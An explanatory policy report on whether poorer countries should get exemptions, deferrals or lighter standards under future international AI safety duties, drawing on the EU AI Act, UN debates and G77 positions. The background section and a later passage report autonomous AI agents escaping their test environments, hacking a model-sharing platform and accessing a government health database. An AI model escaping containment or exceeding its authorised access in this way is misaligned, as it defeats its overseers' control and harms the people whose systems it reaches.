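# Development-based exemptions from international AI safety duties

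## Background: AI safety duties, country categories and forms of special treatment

Under many international agreements, poor countries have lighter duties than rich ones. Trade treaties commonly give them longer to comply, and some environmental treaties have exempted them from certain duties. Governments now face the same choice over whether to exempt lower-income countries from managing the risks of advanced AI, let them start later, or require less of them.

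An *AI safety duty* is an obligation to assess, reduce, report or prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It can apply to states directly, or to companies through the states that regulate them. A government short of money, engineers and regulators has reason to want relief from such a duty, but some of the harm could affect people in other countries who had no part in the decision.

The question of exemptions became practical in 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The UN Security Council met the same day to discuss the dangers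 of *frontier models*, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026) records that several developing countries warned there against safety measures that would shut them out of the technology.

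### Duties that exist or are on the table

The European Union has the strictest binding rules, and they apply to companies. Under the 2024 AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models (those usable for many different tasks) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to that class if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Running 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would pass that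 threshold in 29 days.

The threshold is a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, came close to the best American models at the time. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Such a model is not covered automatically, but the Commission can still include it by decision.

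According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the provider of a model in this class must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report serious incidents. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and protect it from theft and tampering. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to assess systemic risks "at Union level". On that wording, a provider need not count harm that would fall wholly on people in Kenya or Peru.

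These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate that the AI Office will need at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030. The rules cover any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and contain no relief for companies from poorer countries. A developer in Bengaluru or Nairobi that wants European customers already faces the full duty if its model is in the class, regardless of what its own government has agreed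 to.

The only binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its framework convention opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. It has not yet taken effect, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The other signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, have signed but not ratified, so the general law of treaties requires them only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már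 nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal.

Even if it enters into force, the convention would do little to regulate frontier models. Private companies build nearly all of them, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Each party chooses how far to extend the obligations to companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the main chapters to private actors, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". No signatory is a low-income country, so the convention's entry into force would not bind any of the poorest states.

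Much of the rest is voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they would set themselves. Signers from outside the West included Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from Abu Dhabi. In the United States, companies that joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 undertook to find and fix safety problems. The accord creates no duty to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and no federal law imposes these requirements. Some states have gone further. A Californian law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*; a New York law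 takes effect in January 2027. China has extensive rules, and its internet regulator recently called for safety testing and safeguards against loss of control, though Delo finds responsibility scattered over several agencies.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the most developed proposal for something wider. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on 21 September 2026. It contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain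 capability thresholds. In Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Twenty-two leaders backed the call at its launch, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The call deals only briefly with poorer countries and contains no country classes or exemptions. The leaders ask that countries in all regions get access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and that oversight not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. They are proposing to help countries meet a standard and do not suggest lowering it. Few poorer countries have endorsed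 the call so far. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed, but no leader of a country on the UN's list of the poorest did.

### Whether there is anything to be exempt from

No treaty open to all states requires them to manage the risks of frontier models. The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, but such resolutions are recommendations. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the March resolution, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). A UN scientific panel of 40 experts began work in February 2026, but its job is to assess AI's effects, and it cannot give orders.

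Agreement on anything firmer looks distant. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a further draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had sponsored the text, and Western governments objected in particular to its passages on sharing technology and aiding development, according to a Russian diplomat in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On military AI, nearly 100 countries pressed for quick binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November, but the talks ended with two more years of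 drafting, as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports.

Poorer countries are also absent from most of the smaller international AI groups. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, finds that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are party to none of seven major international AI initiatives, including those of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Staying outside has not spared these countries any duties, since six of the seven are non-binding declarations, principles or codes, but it has meant that they had no part in the drafting.

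There are currently no global AI safety duties from which a country could be exempted, with two partial exceptions. The EU's rules reach foreign companies through the EU market, and general international law already requires states to take some care to prevent serious cross-border harm, regardless of any AI treaty. Otherwise, the debate is about rules that governments have not yet written. They have several opportunities to start in 2027: a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May, a summit in Geneva in June, and the G20 presidency of the UK, whose government wants a single set of global principles. President Erdoğan of Türkiye has already asked for a full UN convention.

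### Which countries would count

Three ways of deciding which countries qualify for special treatment as poorer countries are in common use. The World Bank groups economies each July by gross national income per person. In July 2025 the low-income group covered economies with up to $1,135 a year and the high-income group those with more than $13,935, with lower-middle and upper-middle groups in between. The United Nations keeps a list of *least developed countries* (LDCs), which had 44 members at the end of 2025. A committee of experts reviews the list every three years against three criteria: income; health and education; and exposure to economic and environmental shocks. A country normally leaves the list once it has passed the thresholds for two of the three criteria at two reviews in a row. Leaving special treatment in this way is called *graduation*.

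The remaining method is to let countries classify themselves. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is "developing" if it says it is, though other members may contest its use of particular privileges. China still describes itself as a developing country there, although it announced in September 2025 that it would seek no new special treatment in WTO negotiations.

None of these methods was designed for AI, and how they sort countries has little to do with who can build or run a dangerous model.

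| Country | World Bank group, July 2025 | On the LDC list | "Developing" at the WTO | A marker of AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Upper-middle income | No | Yes, by its own declaration | 15 notable models in 2024, against 40 from the United States, by Stanford University's count |
| India | Lower-middle income | No | Yes, by its own declaration | About 38,000 AI chips in a subsidised national pool by late 2025 |
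| United Arab Emirates | High income | No | Yes, by its own declaration | Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model, in 2023; a five-gigawatt data-centre campus planned |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Low income | Yes | Yes, as an LDC | About one person in five with electricity in 2023 |

China's income per person was about $13,700 in 2024, a few hundred dollars below the high-income line, and it is one of the two leading AI powers. India's was around $2,700, a fifth of that. Yet if India's chips were all H100s and all worked on one job, they could pass the EU's threshold in about eight days. In practice they are a mix of types spread over many providers and users, so this figure measures only potential. The Emirates, with perhaps 11 million people, are many times richer per head than India, but wealth alone had not brought them to the frontier of AI. Their Falcon 180B model took about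 3.8 × 10^24 operations, by the same rule of thumb as before, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took a year later for a much stronger model.

The choice of list therefore settles a good part of the argument. If every self-declared developing country qualified, China would, and the exemption would cover a large share of the world's frontier development. A line drawn under the lower-middle-income group would leave out China and the Emirates and let in India. Relief for LDCs alone would exclude all three, and today it would probably touch no company that trains frontier models. (Thresholds based on what a country or company does, whatever its income, are a separate approach.)

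Even the LDC list is an imperfect guide to risk, because a country can get AI capacity from abroad. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, then run or alter it given enough computing power. A foreign company can also build a data centre in a country whose average income has hardly changed.

### Four ways to ask for less

Suppose a future treaty turned the first request of the Finland–Norway call into a duty on states. Each state would have to ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction released a frontier model before independent evaluators had tested it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Suppose also that a company in a lower-middle-income country is about to publish an open-weight model covered by the rule. Negotiators could treat that country in four ways.

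Under an *exemption*, the duty does not apply to the country's class, and no date is set for it to start. The company may publish its model untested. This changes only if the country graduates from that class or the parties amend the treaty.

A *deferral* postpones a duty until a set date or event, such as 1 January 2032 or the opening of a regional testing centre. It is milder than an exemption for most duties, but less clearly so for testing open-weight models, because nobody can recall every copy once people have downloaded them. A model released untested in 2031 would still be in circulation after the deferral ended. Rich jurisdictions use deferrals too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. According to Lawfare, the length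 of the delay would depend on whether technical standards were ready. The proposal did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

Under a *lighter standard*, the duty applies to every country from the first day but demands less of poorer ones. A rich country might have to give an outside team six weeks with the model, while a poorer one could let the company run a published set of automatic tests itself and file the results. The loss of safety depends on which tests are dropped. Dropping a check on the quality of the model's legal advice would barely affect people in other countries, but dropping the biological weapons test would remove most of the protection the duty gives them.

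*Assisted compliance* keeps the full test but binds the poorer country only if, or only so far as, others pay for the work or do it. For example, a foreign testing institute might evaluate the model free of charge. Such help could matter a great deal, because expertise in testing is scarce even among rich states. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of nearly $90 million a year and its American counterpart has $15 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Delo. Few poor governments could build an equivalent institute, and it would make little sense to try for the handful of models they are likely to see. The weakness of assisted compliance is that, as defined, the duty lapses if nobody helps, and the company may then publish the model as it could under an exemption. A treaty could instead require the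 model to wait until help arrives, but donors' delays would then hold back the poorer country.

Treaties can combine these forms, for instance with a deferral for LDCs and a lighter standard for countries a little richer.

### Harm that stays and harm that travels

The consequences of all four forms depend on who is harmed if the duty goes unmet. A duty about *local harm* covers cases where the people at risk live in the country that has the duty. For example, if a ministry uses a faulty AI system to decide who receives food aid, and the government has no duty to check the system or has postponed it, the people who go hungry are its own residents. The savings from skipping the check stay in the same country, though they seldom go to the people harmed. A duty about *cross-border harm* covers cases where the people at risk may live elsewhere, such as when a model helps criminals attack foreign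 hospitals, or when an agent escapes its developer's control and gets into another state's computers, as happened to Australia.

AI makes the second kind common, because software is easy to copy and runs almost anywhere. UNCTAD gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide in July 2024. The cause was an ordinary programming mistake that involved neither AI nor malice. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that single countries struggle to constrain such risks through regulation, yet none can remain unaffected by them. According to Outlook India, the UN's scientific panel has described possible loss of human control over AI as a matter of collective security.

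Not all AI harm crosses borders. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also cite the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024. Only 322 of these, about 3 percent, were attacks that affected several member states. The figure covers cyberattacks in general and classifies them by where the victims are, so an attack launched from another continent against one Belgian hospital would not be among the 322. It therefore understates how often harm comes from abroad, but it suggests that much of the damage is confined to one country, wherever the attack began.

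The distinction between domestic and cross-border harm applies to duties more than to models, since one model can cause both. A test of whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in Bengali mainly protects Bengali speakers, most of whom live in Bangladesh and India. A test of whether the same chatbot can find and exploit flaws in banking software protects anyone with a bank account. A treaty could relax the first requirement and keep the second. Reporting duties are easy to misclassify. A report that thieves have copied a model's parameters may be the only warning other governments get, even though it looks like domestic paperwork.

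Some harms that are usually local can also cross borders. For example, a company in an exempt country may sell a hiring system abroad and cause harm in another country's labour market. The importing state can refuse the product or test it before allowing it in, much as the EU does with models offered to Europeans, but it can't do this with an intrusion into its networks.

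## What developing countries have asked for in AI governance

Developing countries have mostly asked for a voice in writing the rules, for money and computing power, and for freedom to set their own national policy. Requests for relief from an AI safety duty are much harder to find. In the most widely reported statements, from a protest by a bloc of developing countries in December 2025 to the UN speeches of September 2026, no government explicitly asks to be excused from testing dangerous models or reporting serious incidents.

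This doesn't prove that nobody has asked. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first meeting on AI governance, and a request could have gone unnoticed in a three-minute speech. Governments also rarely seek relief from rules that nobody has written, which would explain the silence, and some might well ask once a treaty is proposed. But anyone who argues for exemptions today can't claim that poor countries have already plainly asked for them.

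### A principle left out

The nearest thing to a common position among developing countries is a complaint that a 2025 UN text leaves out *common but differentiated responsibilities* (CBDR), the principle that all states share a duty to address a global problem but owe different amounts, according to their contribution and capacity. The text is the outcome of the General Assembly's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process that began in the early 2000s and aims to spread the internet and other digital technology. Members adopted the outcome, known as WSIS+20, by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to *WSIS+20 Review*, a web page by ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies.

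The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates jointly with China, accepted the document but formally recorded its regret. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), Iraq's delegate said on the group's behalf that the omission weakened the text's treatment of development and failed to account for how unequal countries are in capacity and resources. India's delegate called the omission a "dangerous precedent" and promised to oppose it in future negotiations.

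The group's other requests suggest that its appeal to CBDR was mainly a claim that richer states owe more help. It had hoped for stronger text on finance, blunter language about sanctions that cut countries off from technology, and reporting on how automation and AI affect jobs. India objected that the document left its promises of cheap finance and technology transfer to later assessments. Earlier in the negotiations, the group had pressed for predictable, low-cost funding and for each state's sovereignty over its digital policy, according to CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*.

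A state could also one day use the principle to argue that it owes less testing because it has fewer resources. The G77 didn't make that argument in December and had no reason to, since a General Assembly resolution isn't binding. Given India's promise, negotiators of an AI treaty would probably have to address the argument.

A few governments opted out of parts of the WSIS+20 text. Saudi Arabia recorded reservations about references to gender-based violence and reproductive health, and defended the right of states to fit regulation to their cultural and social contexts. Iran dissociated itself from the whole section on human rights. Nigeria said it would read the terms on sexual violence and reproductive health in line with its own laws and norms. These three governments wanted to be free of commitments on rights, and none mentioned dangerous models. The United States also opted out, objecting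 among other things to a fellowship programme that would train officials in AI.

### Civil society's version of the principle

Campaigners have since tried to apply CBDR to AI. On 3 July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, published five demands in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They want an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the building of AI on cheap labour, minerals, energy and water from poorer countries that have little power over the result. They also want CBDR in international AI cooperation, accountability for companies, fairer rules on data, and public investment in computing power.

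Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, quotes at length from the full statement. On common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), the networks ask for global commitments to support locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South. This would require rich countries to do more, but in the passages Lean quotes, the networks do not suggest that poor countries should do less.

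Other parts of the statement are stricter than most government proposals. The networks want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which usually means acting against a serious threat before the science is certain. They call for a global moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights. Their examples include spyware, autonomous weapons, social scoring and tools that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. They also want states to adopt a binding UN treaty on corporate human rights abuses without delay. The moratorium would stop a foreign company from selling a facial recognition system to a ministry in Abuja or Dhaka, and would also stop the ministry from using one. The networks evidently see no conflict between CBDR and strict duties that apply everywhere.

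However, their examples concern surveillance and weapons, so it's unclear from the statement what they would think of testing a model built in Bengaluru for biological weapons risks. They also don't speak for governments, some of which may be buying the systems they want to stop.

The Forum also held a session in Geneva on 9 July about putting the principle into practice, with a Brazilian trade diplomat on the panel. The organisers concede in the programme note, ITU's *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026), that CBDR in digital cooperation "may just be an analogy" for now. Their first question to the panel was what applying it would mean. Until its advocates agree on an answer, negotiators can't use the principle to work out which duties, if any, a poorer country might be exempt from.

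### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in these submissions, while most other groups put safety first. This is evidence that governments have different priorities from companies, academics and campaigners. But the published result doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones, and a government that ranks safety second may still accept a duty to test.

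The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later described four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and gain the capacity to use it as well as access to it. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape who can develop and govern AI. The third is the protection of human rights, and of children in particular, and the fourth is the need for international cooperation. The co-chairs did not suggest fewer duties for poorer countries. They called sustained investment essential but did not specify in the four points who should pay for it.

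The session on safety came closer to the question of relief from duties. Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired it, proposed what she called "minimal viable interoperability": shared terms, comparable risk classes, and incident reports that regulators in different countries could all use. According to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she wanted countries to be free to "sequence implementation according to their institutional capacity", including for testing and incident reporting. In effect, this would let countries defer such measures indefinitely, because she gave neither a date nor a way to tell when a country has enough capacity.

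She set a limit on this freedom, however, saying that respect for national context must not become an excuse for systems that cannot compare evidence or recognise one another's safeguards. She also did not base her case on her own country being poor. Costa Rica belongs to the OECD, and the World Bank has classed it as high-income since July 2025.

Other speakers put more weight on common rules. An EU data protection official pointed to civil aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that developers might move to countries with weaker oversight. He added that differing national rules are hardest on small firms, and on researchers and developers from low-income countries, who may lack the means to follow several regimes. This weakens one practical argument for exemptions, because a Kenyan start-up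 that is exempt at home but sells abroad still has to meet each foreign market's standard, and a single shared standard might cost it less.

Several participants asked for help carrying out safety work. Developing countries need assistance with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting, according to an ITU account of the dialogue. The account quotes Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, calling the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides.

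The South Centre, a think tank founded by developing-country governments, made seven requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). They cover all three of the common kinds: finance, mandatory sharing of technology, and rules that fit together without being uniform, so that each country keeps "policy space". The South Centre also asks that developing countries help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, and gain the ability to test and verify AI systems themselves. This is compatible with asking for relief from safety duties, because a government may want to test the models it imports and still resist a duty to test the ones its own companies release.

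### New Delhi and Shanghai

India and China have each tried to provide an international forum for these requests. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in a series of international AI summits to be held in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed its New Delhi Declaration, according to a South Centre policy brief. "Secure and trusted AI" is one of the declaration's seven themes, alongside others such as access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. The declaration calls for cooperation that respects national sovereignty. It is largely aspirational, with guiding principles, shared tools and a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge, so a poor country can sign it without needing an exemption.

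At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites a Stanford University index figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025. The fund would equal about four days of that investment.

China went further and founded an organisation. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The organisation is meant to coordinate a global framework for AI governance and build capacity in the Global South. In a commentary on it published by the Chinese state news service ECNS (2026), two Shanghai academics write that the approach "starts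 from development, not restriction". They argue that AI is mainly an opportunity for most of the Global South, and that safety must not become a pretext for cutting countries off. They also mention China's pledge of 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years.

This comes about as close as any of these texts to a general case for lighter duties, but the academics don't make one. They write that "safety must be upheld" along with the right to develop, and they speak for themselves, not for Beijing. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, took a firmer line at the Security Council in September, calling for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

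### The September 2026 speeches

Leaders and ministers could speak more freely at the UN in September than their diplomats could when negotiating a joint text, and their requests varied more. Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements from many of them.

| Country | What its speaker wanted | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI, and faster progress towards it | Binding common rules |
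| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape | Voice |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more local processing of critical minerals | Voice, economic development |
| DR Congo | A fund to build capacity, and support for the UN dialogue | Money, voice |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Money and technology |
| Pakistan | Slower frontier development that doesn't shut others out | Access, with restraint |
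| India | Each nation's right to develop and deploy its own models | Policy freedom |
| Nigeria | A technological future that fear does not dictate | Policy freedom, by implication |
| Argentina | No preemptive regulation, and limited liability for companies operating with AI agents | Less regulation |

Türkiye and Barbados both accept that rules should bind states. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI "must be governed" by rules that every state can influence. Her condition concerns how governments write the rules, so Barbados could still seek either a lighter standard for small islands or stricter rules for the large companies whose systems it imports. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, similarly complained that developing countries receive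 standards they had little part in shaping. In the same report, the prime minister of Belize warns that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and leave poorer countries dependent on others. Both leaders were speaking for countries that expect AI to harm them.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries and companies would use a slowdown to control access to the technology. A cap on the most powerful models would have little effect on Pakistan today if it has no company near the limit, but restrictions on buying chips or using finished models could harm it a great deal. The natural remedy is guaranteed access, which exempting Pakistani companies from safety tests would not provide.

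Pakistan wants more restraint in military AI. In November, its ambassador told the Council that humans must keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons and that AI must never target nuclear command systems, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). These limits would bind Pakistan too, since it has nuclear weapons. The ambassador also wanted developing countries to help shape new technologies.

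Nigeria came closest to rejecting the safety agenda. Delivering President Bola Tinubu's speech to the General Assembly, Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He granted that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed this against its uses in health care, education and farming. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, Shettima named no duty that Nigeria would refuse, so a negotiator could use the line to support an exemption or, equally well, to argue for rules that give some weight to benefits.

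India's claim could do more to weaken safety rules, because India is much closer to building powerful models. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar defended each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem through its own models and ways of deploying them. Taken literally, that could include a right to decide how much testing is enough. But he described a right that belongs to every nation, whatever its income, so the United States could invoke it as easily as India. President Javier Milei's case against early regulation also applies to rich and poor countries alike, because he argued from principle and not from Argentina's lack of money. These arguments support fewer international duties for all countries and give no reason to treat poorer ones differently.

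The clearest opposition to global safety rules in September came from the United States, the richest country present. It rejected a global regulator, and President Trump had dismissed the risks of AI as a "hoax". By contrast, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa had signed the Finland–Norway call for mandatory testing.

### Harms that the safety agenda misses

Poorer countries may also want different safety duties. Liz Orembo, a Kenyan policy researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa, makes this case in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). She separates *model risks*, which come from what a system can do, from *deployment risks*, which arise when a particular institution uses it on a particular population. Safety institutes concentrate on model risks, testing whether a model can deceive people, break into computers or help someone build a weapon. Orembo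 accepts that these dangers are real, but argues that many Africans already face more ordinary ones, such as credit scoring that shuts out informal workers or a welfare system that gives people no way to appeal.

Her most striking example comes from the UN's scientific panel, which highlighted cases where machine translation mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every frontier test and still make this mistake, because the tests seldom include the languages concerned. Many safety rules also depend on working courts, data protection authorities and a press able to expose failures. Where those are weak, even a full transparency report from a company may lead to no action.

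Orembo wants a regional safety institute under the African Union, which could pool scarce experts from 54 countries and test imported systems in African languages and conditions. She doesn't ask for African countries to have fewer duties. She thinks governments that stay outside the existing network of safety institutes give up a say in the agenda and a chance to check foreign systems.

Orembo's argument casts doubt on whether a treaty could safely relax duties about local harm while keeping those about cross-border harm. Such a treaty might drop a required test of medical translation into Hausa, leaving a patient in Kano with only the tests that also protect foreigners. Nigeria could still require the translation test under its own law, but Orembo argues that many governments lack the institutions to do so.

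The two kinds of risk overlap, since a model that is good at hacking can shut down a hospital in Nairobi as well as one in Berlin. Orembo does not estimate how much harm each kind does in Africa, and she could hardly do so if, as she argues, nobody is measuring deployment risks properly. But her examples show that current tests miss serious harms, which is enough to undermine the assumption that lower-income countries would gain from less safety work.

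### Who "the Global South" is

Cai and Guan, two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, doubt that the countries making these requests are a single political actor, though they are often grouped under one name. They sort the countries into four types based on what they can do (judged by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions) and what they want (judged by strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships). Most members of the African Union put development first. The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN tries to balance different sets of rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seek control over their own technology and regulation. The island states of the Pacific and Caribbean work mainly through regional and international bodies.

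The September speeches fit this scheme fairly well. Jaishankar defended national models, as one would expect from the Indian type, and Barbados, which was due to host a meeting of the UN's scientific panel in November, did put its faith in common institutions. Kenya and South Africa fit less neatly. Their presidents supported mandatory testing, which shows that a government may put development first and still want frontier models controlled.

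China's position is the most awkward. Cai and Guan group it with the United States and the EU as one of three powers that set the terms for others, but at the UN the G77 speaks as the "Group of 77 and China". Costa Rica's minister told the Geneva session that China produced 35 notable models in 2025, while all countries other than China and the United States produced 13 combined. If a future treaty lightened duties for every country the G77 and China speak for together, those countries would account for most of the notable models from outside the United States.

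Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues. They list affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI in public services, but not safety rules. They also recommend "phased governance pathways" for countries with limited capacity, which is closer to a deferral than anything the leaders requested in September. However, this is a proposal from two scholars, and their own account of which countries have capacity implies that it would suit Pacific islands and many African states far better than India or the Emirates.

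## The Asian values argument

In the early 1990s, several Asian governments argued that international human rights standards leaned too heavily on Western ideas and that Asian societies could apply them differently. This became known as the "Asian values" argument. Saudi Arabia used the same kind of argument in the WSIS+20 review when it defended the right of states to fit digital regulation to their own culture. The original argument concerned how governments treat people at home, not dangerous technology, but a government could also claim a different standard under an AI treaty on the grounds that its people value different things.

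### From Bangkok to Vienna

The argument entered diplomacy through preparations for the UN's World Conference on Human Rights, held in Vienna in June 1993. Delegates from 34 governments, from Japan and Kuwait to Bangladesh and Nepal, met in Bangkok that spring to agree on an Asian position. They produced the Bangkok Declaration, formally the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (United Nations, 1993). In its eighth paragraph, the governments recognised that human rights are universal but added that states must consider them "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities" and of differences in history, culture and religion.

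The Bangkok Declaration mostly concerns sovereignty and money, and it never uses the words "Asian values". The governments discouraged donors from tying aid to human rights and insisted on non-interference. They described poverty as a major obstacle to enjoying rights and blamed the world economy for holding back development. They also agreed that all categories of rights deserve equal emphasis and that "no violation of human rights can be justified". The declaration contains no claim that a poor state may put off rights until it is richer.

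Pat Walsh, who worked for an Australian council of aid organisations, thought the declaration had more to do with the rights of states than with human rights. His *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (1993) also shows that the governments disagreed among themselves. China, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia pressed hardest for flexibility. Japan, the world's largest donor at the time, joined the consensus but dissented from parts of it. Its delegates said that expressing concern about grave violations was not interference, and announced that Japan would take human rights into account when giving aid.

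Asian campaigners had held their own meeting in the same city a few days earlier. According to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Overview*, activists feared that governments would insist on an Asian version of human rights. About 240 people from 110 organisations agreed on a rival text, the *Bangkok NGO Declaration on Human Rights* (United Nations, 1993), which Walsh reprints in full. They affirmed that universal standards "are rooted in many cultures" and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate them, including those that harm women. They denied that defending human rights encroaches on sovereignty, and rejected trading one set of rights for another. They also wrote that governments should make children's rights a paramount concern "regardless of considerations of national capacity and security".

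The campaigners shared some of the governments' economic complaints and called for debt relief and an overhaul of international finance. They believed that rich states owed poor ones more, but that this did not reduce what a poor state owed its own people. The southern civil society networks that demanded CBDR for AI in 2026 took much the same position.

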